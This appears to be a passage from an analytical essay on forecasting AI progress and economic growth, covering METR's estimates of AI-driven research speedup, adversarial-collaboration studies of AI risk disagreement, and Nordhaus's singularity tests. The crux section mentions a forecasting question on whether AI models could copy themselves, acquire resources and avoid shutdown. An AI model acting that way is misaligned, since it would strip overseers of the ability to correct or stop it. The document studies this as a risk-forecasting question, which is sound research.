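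New training methods are another possible cause of faster AI progress, since they can speed it up for a while without AI contributing to its own development. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an earlier acceleration around the time developers began training models to reason at length before answering. One of its four measures showed no acceleration, perhaps because models got few attempts and no tools on it, conditions that the newer training had not focused on.

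Anthropic's employees told METR that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, far more than the measured acceleration. They may be overestimating, but both figures could be right if AI made about half of the research process 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, since that would speed up the whole process by about 1.9 times. A better model could then raise the overall speedup to at most about 2.1 times unless it took over some of the other half. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but much of that analysis is redacted.

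### How strong the loop would have to be

A doubled pace can be a single step up, or it can be the beginning of an acceleration that sustains itself. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress keeps speeding up with no increase in human researchers, computers or other outside inputs. They multiply three quantities:

return to research × gain in research effort from better AI × gain in AI capability from better software > 1

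They set the return to research, which is *r* in the software feedback model, at about 1 because software efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one scale. By their estimate, doubling the efficiency of AI software adds about 4.5 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points would have to double research effort, an increase of about 15% per point with continuous compounding.

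To see how close AI is to this threshold, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed AI had added little to engineers' productivity at the start of the period. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling software efficiency would raise research effort by about half, so the loop would speed up progress but not sustain it.

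The fourfold figure is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. With that figure, the loop would have to be only about 1.8 times stronger to sustain itself, whereas Naam concludes that it would have to be five to ten times stronger. The economists' formula gives Naam's range if productivity rises by a factor of 1.3 to 1.6 over the same 16 points, so different beliefs about how much AI helps researchers are enough to explain the whole gap.

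Other inputs can reverse the result. The economists cite one estimate that software efficiency rises tenfold a year instead of threefold. With research effort still tripling, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% a point, below the 9% estimate. But research effort may also have grown faster than the economists assumed, which would lower the return. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

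The loop may also be getting stronger. Anthropic's employees reported about twice the productivity gain with the newest internal model that they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. If that doubled research effort, it would meet the threshold as long as the newer model scored no more than about 4.5 points higher than Mythos 5. But research also needs computers and data, so doubling workers' productivity should increase total research effort by less than a factor of two. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, two of the authors, call the calibration "very loose" in a note published by METR (2026) and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calculation shows which measurements matter, but it doesn't establish whether AI meets the threshold.

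### From capability to output

Even a self-sustaining loop might do little for the economy at first. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Narrow capabilities are enough to speed up AI research.

Survey evidence that AI has made firms more productive is weak so far. In a 2026 study cited by Cunningham and colleagues, Ivan Yotzov and colleagues surveyed more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten said that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three. Together, these forecasts imply about 0.6% less employment. The expected productivity gain is less than half a percentage point a year. That is several times the annual gain in Acemoglu's estimate, but ordinary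 year-to-year variation in productivity growth could easily hide it.

Technical workers report much larger effects. In a survey by METR (2026), they estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. Both groups could be right, since these workers account for a small part of most firms' costs. If programmers make up 3% of a firm's costs and AI lets half as many do the same work, the firm's costs fall by 1.5%.

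There is also direct evidence that people overestimate their gains. In an early-2025 trial, METR found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, whereas the workers in the survey believed they had been gaining from it at about that time. When METR (2026) repeated the trial, developers from the first study took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, but the margin of error for both groups included no effect. METR thinks AI probably did speed developers up, and that the true effect could be much larger among the developers and tasks missing from the experiment.

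More code doesn't necessarily mean more software. The Next Web reports that by mid-2026 GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, was handling 275 million code updates a week. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that coding activity had risen far more than software releases. Bottlenecks would produce this gap, because a release also requires testing, review and a decision that users want the product. The same pattern appears on a smaller scale inside Anthropic, where employees merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that this plausibly means each researcher is more than twice as productive, a much smaller gain than the increase in code.

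AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than anything in the productivity statistics. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of about threefold a year, except at Anthropic. Todd attributed the early 2026 acceleration in revenue to Anthropic, and suggested that its growth might slow to the industry's pace now that it had caught up with OpenAI. Revenue shows that customers find AI worth paying for, but some of that money would otherwise have gone to other software or services. Revenue can also understate AI's value, because many people would pay far more for a chatbot than they do.

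Such growth cannot continue for long without changing the whole economy. If, for example, the industry's revenue equals 0.1% of world output and triples every year, it will match today's entire world output in just over six years. Either revenue growth slows sharply before then, or the world economy grows at an unprecedented rate. The companies' spending on computers faces the same limit, and investors finance much of it because they expect future revenue. Local opposition can also slow this spending. At least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after residents objected.

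GDP counts data centre construction as output as soon as it happens. A boom in AI investment can therefore raise GDP before AI has made firms in other industries more productive, and a fall in investment can lower GDP while those firms are learning to use AI well. Productivity outside the AI industry is a better measure of whether AI's capabilities are increasing output, but it also has a timing problem.

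### The productivity J-curve

When a firm adopts a general-purpose technology, it often has to spend years redesigning work, training staff and organizing data. Productivity statistics include the cost of this effort but mostly leave out the asset it creates. Measured productivity therefore dips at first and later rises above its starting point, a pattern the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the productivity J-curve.

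Suppose a firm has 100 workers who produce 100 units a year. It assigns five of them to reorganize the firm around AI, and output falls to 95 units. Measured productivity therefore falls by 5%, although the five are building something valuable. Once they finish and return to their old jobs, the firm produces 110 units, and measured productivity rises by almost 16% from its low point. This rise exaggerates the immediate improvement, because part of it is the return on the earlier reorganization, which nobody counted as output at the time.

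National figures average firms at different stages of adopting AI. If, for every firm that has finished reorganizing and gained 10%, two are still reorganizing and have each lost 5%, the gain and losses cancel out. The statistics would then show no effect, just as they would if AI were useless. National figures similarly showed little effect in the early decades of electrification.

Given the J-curve, flat productivity does not prove that AI has failed. But the same explanation could be offered for a technology that never raises productivity, so it is no reason to expect a rise. Relying on it requires evidence of the hidden investment and of early adopters that have pulled ahead of similar firms. The executives' answers are weak support at best, because most reported no change, while a firm in the middle of a costly reorganization might report a fall. Many firms may not have begun reorganizing.

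### What each view expected by now

On the normal-technology view, AI methods would improve rapidly but affect the economy slowly. The survey of executives fits this prediction well, as does the difference between writing code and releasing software. Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for recursive self-improvement, but people still direct the research at both laboratories, so METR's findings do not clearly fall under that exception.

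People who hold the self-improvement view also expect little economic change at this stage, because they think AI will transform AI research first. They disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor about what an acceleration inside a few laboratories means. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz interprets METR's findings as several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Naam judges the same scenario by how long agents can do research unaided, and finds reality far behind it. The two measures can differ because AI can greatly speed up research as an assistant before it can do any long project alone.

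The slowdown view predicted that each step of progress would require more effort, and the spending figures that Garicano and Imas studied fit that prediction. A doubled pace of progress without faster growth in training compute is harder for this view to explain. But Jones's equation allows progress to speed up when research effort does, and AI agents have added a great deal of effort. The acceleration view makes the weakest prediction about 2026. It expects growth to take off when AI can replace labour across research and production, so ordinary growth before then is little evidence against it.

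Some more specific predictions have done badly. Mowshowitz reports that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, well below METR's central estimate, though within its widest range. Scott Alexander's argument that eager users would set the pace of diffusion looks right for programmers and AI laboratories, but nine in ten executives had seen no effect on their firms. In August 2025, superforecasters gave an 8% chance, and experts a 20% chance, that effective compute (computing power combined with better software) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Anthropic's doubled pace should raise those estimates somewhat, but it is one company's progress on one index, and a lasting acceleration would have to continue after coding agents had delivered any one-off gain.

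## How researchers have tried to locate the disagreement

People on different sides of this debate can read the same measurement, such as METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, without changing their forecasts. Some researchers have therefore tried to find out exactly where the sides disagree instead of which side is right. One method is an adversarial collaboration, a study run with people who disagree to find out why they do.

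### Twenty-two people who disagreed

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts and superforecasters did little to change each other's minds in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, despite four months of discussion. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly encountered the arguments for AI risk, and others that the experts spent too much time with people who agreed with them.

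In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller, more intensive study to test such explanations. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the 22 participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this as either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or world output below $1 trillion a year. The study was mainly about risk, not economic growth, but many of the participants' reasons concerned how fast AI could change the world.

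The organizers picked people because they disagreed, so the gap between the groups does not show how divided opinion is in general. The eleven sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists whom the organizers expected to give a chance above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended some of them.

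For eight weeks, the participants argued on an online forum and wrote out reasons for their forecasts. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group. The pair summarized each other's views and looked for questions whose answers might change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics had extra reading, including a series of essays by Karnofsky, and could question AI risk specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere.

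| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' median forecast rose slightly while their mean fell, so they did not move clearly in either direction. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six attributed this to how governments and the public had begun to respond to AI, not to anything the sceptics had told them.

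Small shifts in belief are common in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in them whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% gave answers that amounted to "it's complicated".

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. The groups might not have engaged with each other's arguments. They might have expected different things by 2030, or different things in the longer run. Or they might have had different views of the world that went well beyond AI.

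They found moderate evidence against the first explanation. In a final survey, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and each group described the other's case much as the other group did. Both groups knew, for instance, that the sceptics relied on the difficulty of killing everyone and on the lack of real examples of AI doing great harm. The organizers judged the match themselves, and they accept that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer. Still, eight more weeks of the same discussion would probably not have led the groups to agree.

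### Measuring whether a question is a crux

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's mind about a larger question. People often say that some event would change their minds, but an event that almost certainly won't happen does little to help settle an argument. When Rosenberg and colleagues looked for cruxes, they therefore considered both how much each answer would change people's minds and how likely that answer was.

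The participants and organizers came up with about 250 ideas. The organizers turned 33 of the most promising into quick forecasting questions, which took about ten minutes each, and asked for longer forecasts on four. For a question about what would happen by 2030, each participant gave the probability of a yes and a new forecast of catastrophe by 2100 supposing the answer was yes. The organizers could then work out the forecast supposing the answer was no, because a consistent forecaster's present view has to be the average of the two:

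forecast now = chance of yes × forecast if yes + chance of no × forecast if no

The question that brought the groups closest together was whether METR, or a similar organization, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside a controlled environment. The table shows the answers of two participants, called Blake and Yael in the report. They were the median pair when all 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant were ranked by how much this question would reduce their disagreement.

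| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Forecast of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Forecast if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Forecast if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

A yes would widen the gap and a no would narrow it. To average the two gaps, one needs a single probability for yes, although Blake and Yael give different ones. Rosenberg and colleagues use the geometric mean of their odds. Blake's odds are 0.15/0.85, or 0.176, and Yael's are 0.315/0.685, or 0.460. The square root of their product is 0.285, which corresponds to a probability of 22.2%. The expected gap is then

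0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

so the answer should close the gap by about one point. The published figures are slightly different: a gap of 21.48 points, which is 1.22 points or about 5% smaller than the original. The difference probably arises because the formal measure uses logarithms, which give more weight to changes among very small probabilities.

This calculation depends on Blake and Yael disagreeing about the chance of a yes. The expected gap stays at 22.7 points if the answers are weighted by Yael's 31.5% chance of a yes, but falls to about 20.9 if they are weighted by Blake's 15%. Blake expects events to reassure Yael, while Yael's present forecast already allows for both answers. If any two people give an event the same probability, they can't expect that learning whether it happened will reduce their disagreement, though one of the two answers might. So two forecasters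 who agreed about everything up to 2030 would have no reason to expect events before then to narrow their disagreement about 2100, however large it was.

Rosenberg and colleagues describe a hypothetical case at the opposite extreme. Alice puts the chance of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both would put it at 90% if AI caused an enormous acceleration of growth by 2030, and below 1% if it did not, but Alice gives that acceleration a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Finding out by 2030 whether it had happened would therefore remove nearly all their disagreement. The real participants' disagreement fit this pattern much less closely than one might have hoped.

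Even the METR question would narrow the disagreement mostly through a negative answer. The median sceptic would have raised their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% after a yes, but gave a yes only a 1% chance. The concerned group gave it a 25% chance, and would have become somewhat less worried if 2030 passed without one. Participants also disagreed about what a yes would mean. Some thought it would show that dangerous AI was coming sooner, and others that evaluators were good enough to catch it in time.

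Five per cent may matter more than it seems to, because the years from 2023 to 2030 were only about a tenth of the time to 2100 and the measure takes one question at a time. The organizers did not ask for forecasts conditional on several answers together, and a run of surprises might have had a much larger effect. The study also had only 22 participants, and a different sample could easily change many of its question rankings.

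A second measure, for individuals, compares the value of learning a question's answer with the value of an imaginary oracle that reveals whether AI causes a catastrophe by 2100. At least half the people in each group had a question worth 5% to 10% as much to them as the oracle. Even a score of 5% can reflect a large change of mind. For example, a question with a 20% chance of a yes could score about 5% for someone who starts with a 25% forecast of catastrophe, if a yes would lower that forecast to about 6% and a no would raise it to about 30%.

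Some popular topics turned out to be poor cruxes. One question was whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 10%, but learning the answer would not have changed the median forecast of catastrophe in either group. Several participants pointed out that growth was that high in the late 1990s, and many saw no clear link between such growth and AI risk.

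Among questions that would resolve by 2030, the most informative one for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster would put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. If those researchers did, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6%, while the median sceptic's would not change. Rosenberg and colleagues think this mostly reflects trust that respected peers would have good reasons. If so, these questions are proxies for evidence that nobody could yet describe, and they don't help to locate the disagreement.

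### Four centuries of difference

The groups were much closer on some questions about the longer run. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, the loss of half the population, or a collapse in human well-being within the next thousand years, and the median concerned participant gave 40%.

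The concerned group put most of that probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs over the whole thousand years. A 30% probability spread evenly over a thousand years would put only about 2% before 2100. The organizers also asked by what year AI would have displaced humans as the main force deciding what happens in the future. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics.

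The thousand-year question covered a longer period and also counted outcomes milder than extinction, so timing may not fully explain why the two groups' answers were closer. Asked how likely it was that AI would kill more than 60% of people within a five-year period before 2100, the median concerned participant said 32% and the median sceptic 1%. Most of the gap therefore remained when the question counted a somewhat less extreme disaster. This suggests that the longer period did more to narrow the gap, but it doesn't settle the matter, because the thousand-year question also counted very low well-being.

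The two groups' timelines differ mostly because they disagree about what happens after AI becomes very capable. The sceptics thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all cognitive work within the century, but their median date for AI becoming the dominant force was three and a half centuries later. Some argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities, or that a long tail of tasks would still require people. The sceptics were also more confident than the concerned group that society would respond adequately to danger. Their reasoning is similar to the normal-technology view, but it concerns power and safety instead of productivity.

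Rosenberg and colleagues also found differences that went beyond AI. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents as humans spread across the world. Each group had picked a reference class and treated it as the natural one. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated.

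Researchers can partly test which habit of mind works better. The Forecasting Research Institute says in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* that it will check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about long-term risks. If they do, that will be a reason to listen to them, but not a decisive one, because someone who is good at forecasting 2030 may be no better than anyone else at forecasting 2100.

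### Doubts about AI and doubts about its effects

In the same study, the median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that economic growth would exceed 15% in some year before 2070, while the median sceptic gave 2%. Yet the two groups agreed almost exactly about how capable AI would be by 2100.

There are two quite different ways to arrive at 2%. A forecaster might doubt that such capable AI will exist before 2070, or might expect it to exist and do little for growth. If growth that fast requires very capable AI, then

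chance of fast growth = chance of capable AI in time × chance of fast growth if it arrives

The figures below are illustrations, apart from those in the last column, which match the two medians.

| | Chance of capable AI in time | Chance of fast growth if it arrives | Chance of fast growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts the technology | 4% | 50% | 2% |
| Doubts the effect | 80% | 2.5% | 2% |
| Expects both | 86% | 50% | 43% |

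The first two people would give the same answer in an ordinary survey, but they disagree with the third about different things. The first should change her mind if AI keeps improving quickly. The second has already allowed for that, and would want to see whether capable AI raises output in firms that use it heavily. Researchers could distinguish the two views by asking economists and AI researchers for a growth forecast that assumes rapid AI progress, as well as for their overall forecast.

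Such questions need careful wording, because someone who takes "rapid progress" to mean higher test scores is answering a different question from someone who takes it to mean strong AGI. The assumed arrival date matters too, since AI that arrives in 2069 has little time to affect growth before 2070.

Rosenberg and colleagues point out a further ambiguity. A conditional forecast can be about what an event would cause or about what else would probably be true if it happened, and most of their participants seem to have answered the second way. One concerned participant said that growth above 15% would lower their estimate of the risk, because it would mean that humanity had already survived a year with extremely powerful AI. Similarly, an economist who assumes rapid AI progress may also imagine the heavy investment and permissive laws that made it possible, and these might raise growth on their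 own.

### A workshop that failed to find a quarrel

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, hosted a two-day workshop. The attendees included Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, and Thomas Larsen, who had worked on *AI 2027*. They tried to find near-term questions on which the *AI 2027* group strongly disagreed with Narayanan and Kapoor, but to their surprise they found none.

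Carlini then brought together three contributors to *AI 2027* (Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland) and Narayanan and Kapoor to write down what they agreed on. Asterisk published the result, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in November 2025. Its main shared predictions follow.

| Shared prediction | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Automating parts of AI research speeds up the whole, but not dramatically | Before strong AGI |
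| AI spreads gradually, and people whose tasks it takes over can usually move to others | Before strong AGI |
| AI may beat the best humans on most existing tests | By 2027 or 2028 |
| Strong AGI has probably not arrived, most work is still done by people, and AI cannot discover new science independently | Early 2029 |
| AI may still fail at simple errands, such as booking a flight on an ordinary website | End of 2029 |
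| AI proves at least as important as the internet | No date |

They also agreed that if somebody developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, the world would not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that their view would then have failed or stopped being useful. The two sides disagreed about whether this would happen. In the statement, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expected that people would outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

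Those dates reflect the familiar disagreement over whether a company could produce such a system just by automating AI research, or whether the system would also need feedback from the outside world, which would limit the pace. This is a factual question, and a more precise one than whether progress will be "fast" or "slow".

The prediction about tests has held up well so far. ARC-AGI-3, part of a series of tests that the statement mentions, gives AI systems unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve. When it came out in March 2026, the best model scored below 1%. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the foundation's standard conditions and 99.9% with software features that OpenAI had designed. The two sides had already acknowledged that they disagreed about what such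 scores would mean. Narayanan and Kapoor think the tests are poor measures of real work. The *AI 2027* group accepts that there is a gap between the tests and real work, but considers some tests important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research.

The evidence so far also fits the prediction of gradual diffusion, since nine in ten executives in the survey described earlier had seen no effect on productivity or employment. Whether AI research has sped up "dramatically" is harder to decide, because METR put the speedup at Anthropic at 1.9 times but the statement set no threshold. The prediction about science isn't due until 2029, but an AI model has already solved a famous open problem in mathematics. That is some evidence against the prediction, though whether the solution counts as independent discovery depends on how much people directed the work.

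Several of the predictions are so cautious that they could hardly fail. Someone can agree that AI "may" still fail to book a flight in 2029 without expecting it to fail. "Probably not" can also cover very different forecasts. A forecaster whose median date for strong AGI is 2030 might give it a 40% chance of arriving before 2029, while someone who expects it to take many decades might say 1%. Both would agree that it will probably not arrive by then. Yet its absence in 2029 would be 0.99/0.60, or about 1.65, times as probable on the second forecast as on the first. Its absence would therefore be some evidence for the second forecast, though weak, while its arrival would be overwhelming evidence for the first. So the next few years may still teach the two sides something, even though the workshop found no event on which they held strong and opposite expectations.

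The six also promised to work together on metrics that would show in advance which future was approaching. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor said they would expand their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into an early warning system that detects when agents become capable enough to transform work in a particular field. Such a system would test their own view more strictly, because once agents can clearly do the work, any further delay has to come from habits, institutions and laws. If there is hardly any delay, those barriers are weaker than they think.

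### Whether the dispute is philosophical

Fisher and Severini argue that well-informed people who agree about the near future but disagree about the century may not really be arguing about AI. They contrast "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, with a more mixed group of sceptics, who doubt it. Some transformationalists, such as Vinge and Kurzweil, hold a strong form of the view and treat the change as inevitable. Others, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, hold a weak form and treat it as likely if present trends continue and superintelligence is feasible.

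In their account, the camps disagree on three questions: whether intelligence can exist outside living things, what period a technological forecast should cover, and what path technology follows over the long term. They think people answer these questions mainly with metaphors and views of history, so technical experts have no special authority on them.

The joint statement gives them some support. The six people who made it all know AI systems well, yet they still held different views of the long run. But a dispute can persist among experts without being philosophical. Two geologists might disagree for decades about when a volcano will erupt, and the eruption will still show who was closer.

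The question about non-biological intelligence matters less to forecasts of growth than it seems to. A machine that can design a drug or run a warehouse affects output whether or not philosophers would call it intelligent, and people can check whether it does the job. Even the sceptics among the Forecasting Research Institute's participants thought that AI would probably surpass people at nearly all cognitive work by 2100, so the question did not divide them. However, Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence either incoherent or impossible, depending on its definition, and think people might not recognise AGI even after it had arrived. Forecasters can avoid most of these conceptual disputes by asking about particular jobs, costs and dates.

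The choice of period is largely a matter of judgment, as argued in the first section. But once two people agree on a date, what will have happened by then is a factual question.

The long-term path of technology is the most empirical of the three, since people can measure its causes. But drawing conclusions from that evidence requires an argument, and people disagree about how far to trust arguments. Fisher and Severini have a better case here. The sceptics in the 2023 study objected that extinction would require many separate things to go wrong. Five independent steps, each with an 80% chance, all happen only about 33% of the time. Yael replied that survival also requires many things to go right. The same arithmetic can make either outcome look unlikely, depending on which one is broken into steps, and we can't determine by observation which list of steps is the natural one.

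Fisher and Severini conclude that the strong transformationalist carries a heavy burden of argument. That is fair for anyone who calls the transformation inevitable, but it applies much less to someone who gives explosive growth a one in three chance, because that person isn't claiming that history must follow a particular course.

### Whether the worldviews can be mixed

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* warns against the middle ground that many readers look for between its view and that of *AI 2027*. Narayanan and Kapoor think both are coherent worldviews, each with closely connected assumptions, predictions, vocabulary and ways of interpreting evidence. Someone who combines parts of both may end up with an account that contradicts itself. They add that if they are wrong, they will probably be entirely wrong rather than slightly wrong.

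Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the difficulty with their own exchanges. People on the *AI 2027* side ask them what the world will look like in 2035 or 2045, and see the lack of an answer as a defect. Narayanan and Kapoor think writing such scenarios makes sense only within the other worldview, because they believe so much depends on what people and institutions decide.

Narayanan and Kapoor had a similar disagreement with Scott Alexander about human forecasting ability. They predicted that AI would not forecast much better than trained people, and Alexander replied that there was no reason for evolution on the African savanna to produce the best possible forecasters. But Narayanan and Kapoor had meant people equipped with tools, so the two sides were using the same words for different comparisons. If they specified the comparison, for instance a trained team with simple software against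 an AI system working alone, a forecasting contest could settle the disagreement.

The claim that the views can't be mixed seems too strong, partly for reasons that Narayanan and Kapoor themselves give. They say that their economic and safety arguments overlap very little, and that a reader can coherently accept one without the other. The joint statement even combines the two views in sequence, with AI behaving as a normal technology until strong AGI and not afterwards. A forecaster can also consistently expect software research to accelerate sharply while hospitals and courts change slowly, provided they explain how the two are connected.

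Their warning does apply to averaging the forecasts. Suppose a reader gives a 70% chance to growth of 3% a year in the 2060s and a 30% chance to growth of 30%. The average is about 11%, but the reader has no reason to expect that rate, because neither account includes a mechanism that would produce it. If the reader is unsure which account is right, the forecast should have two separate peaks, and new evidence should move probability from one to the other instead of adjusting a single number.

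## Which observations would tell the views apart

An observation helps someone choose between two views only if the views give it different probabilities. Suppose a reader gives explosive growth this century a 20% chance, and world growth then stays below 4% a year until 2030. If explosive growth is coming, this outcome might have a probability of 0.9, since most of the century would still remain. If it isn't coming, the probability might be 0.99. By Bayes' rule, the reader's new estimate is

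(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.99) ≈ 18.5%

Growth above 4% has a probability of 0.1 in the first case and 0.01 in the second, so observing it would raise the estimate to about 71%. But the overall probability of observing it is less than 3%.

A single year of ordinary growth is therefore weak evidence against explosive growth, but many such years add up to stronger evidence. Suppose a reader gives explosive growth a 20% chance and thinks that, if it happens, it is equally likely to start before or after 2060. Ordinary growth until 2060 would lower that chance to about 11%. To learn faster, the reader would need signs that appear before output growth accelerates.

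### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the Yale economist William Nordhaus looked in American data for signs of a singularity, which he defines as the time when growth passes 20% a year. The cost of computing fell by 53% a year between 1940 and 2014, but production also needs labour, energy and materials. Nordhaus argues that the effect on growth depends on how easily information can replace them.

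Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If σ is above 1, firms switch to a cheaper input so heavily that its share of total cost rises. If σ is below 1, its share falls, and the scarce inputs end up limiting growth. In Nordhaus's model,

growth of output = capital's share × growth of effective capital + labour's share × growth of labour

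Effective capital counts machines by how much they can do. When σ is above 1 and machines keep improving, capital's share approaches 100%, so a fixed number of workers no longer holds growth back. People invest part of the extra output in more machines, and growth accelerates. Nordhaus simulated an economy with constant labour, a σ of 1.25 and capital that improved by 10% a year. Growth exceeded the range of his chart after about 70 years, even though the rate of improvement never changed. Wages also soared, because total output grew faster than workers' share of it shrank.

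He derived six tests from the supply side of the economy.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | American data | Result | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour (σ above 1) | Earlier studies and recent figures | Unclear, since σ is close to 1 | None |
| Productivity growth rises | 1890–2014 | Failed: growth peaked in the 1950s | None |
| Capital's share of income rises | 1948–2015 | Passed: up almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 | About 2100, give or take 20 years |
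| Capital rises ever faster relative to output | Since 1960 | Failed: the ratio fell slowly | None |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | 1960–2012 | Passed, though the share of computers recently fell | More than 100 years away |
| Productivity speeds up outside information technology, which would reveal unmeasured gains | Up to 2014 | Failed | None |

To get the dates, Nordhaus extended each trend in capital's share until it reached 80%, the level at which growth in his simulation passes 20% a year. He also tested consumer demand using 89 categories of spending since 1929. The categories whose prices fell fastest took a slightly smaller share of spending over time, which slowed growth by about 0.1% a year. He concluded that "the Singularity is not near".

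Robin Hanson discussed an early draft in *Failed Singularity Model* on Overcoming Bias, and reported that the data contradicted four of the six predictions. The 2017 revision instead counts three as failures and one as unclear.

The implied dates are weaker evidence than the failures, because extending the old trend assumes that technology keeps improving at its old pace, which people who hold the self-improvement view dispute. In a standard model of this kind, the ratio of capital's share to labour's share grows at (1 − 1/σ) times the growth rate of effective capital per worker, or one fifth of that rate if σ is 1.25. If effective capital per worker grows by 10% a year, a capital share of 40% rises by about half a point in the first year, much as the American share did after 2000, and takes about 90 years to reach 80%. If AI raised that growth to 30% a year, the same change would take about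 30 years.

They would also have expected the productivity tests to fail in 2014, when AI did almost none of the research. So the results are stronger evidence against the idea that ordinary progress in computing was already leading to a singularity than against a later singularity caused by AI. In *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter accepted the tests as evidence against a singularity soon but did not trust them more than Roodman's long-run curve, because they use fairly short-term data and a more opinionated model. The commenter also thought that about forty years of relative stagnation should delay any forecast of acceleration by at least 20 to 40 years.

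### The same signs in 2026

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* repeats the exercise with recent data and updates it every month. The lab keeps Nordhaus's tests of productivity, capital's share and information capital. It drops two others because they are hard to measure, and the ratio of capital to output because a singularity could push it either way. The ratio might rise at first, if machines multiply before they raise output much, and fall later, if each machine produces far more. The ratio was one of the three tests that failed in Nordhaus's analysis, and that failure may not be evidence against a singularity.

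The lab adds other indicators, including energy use and real interest rates. Interest rates could give an early warning, because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them higher rates. Another indicator is the share of a product's price that pays for capital instead of labour, counted across its whole supply chain. This share would reach 100% if machines could make more machines without any human work.

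| Evidence of transformation, 1 July 2026 | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; information equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and research assets; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth of output, of total factor productivity and of labour productivity; capital's share along the supply chain, for electronics and for the highest sector; energy consumption |

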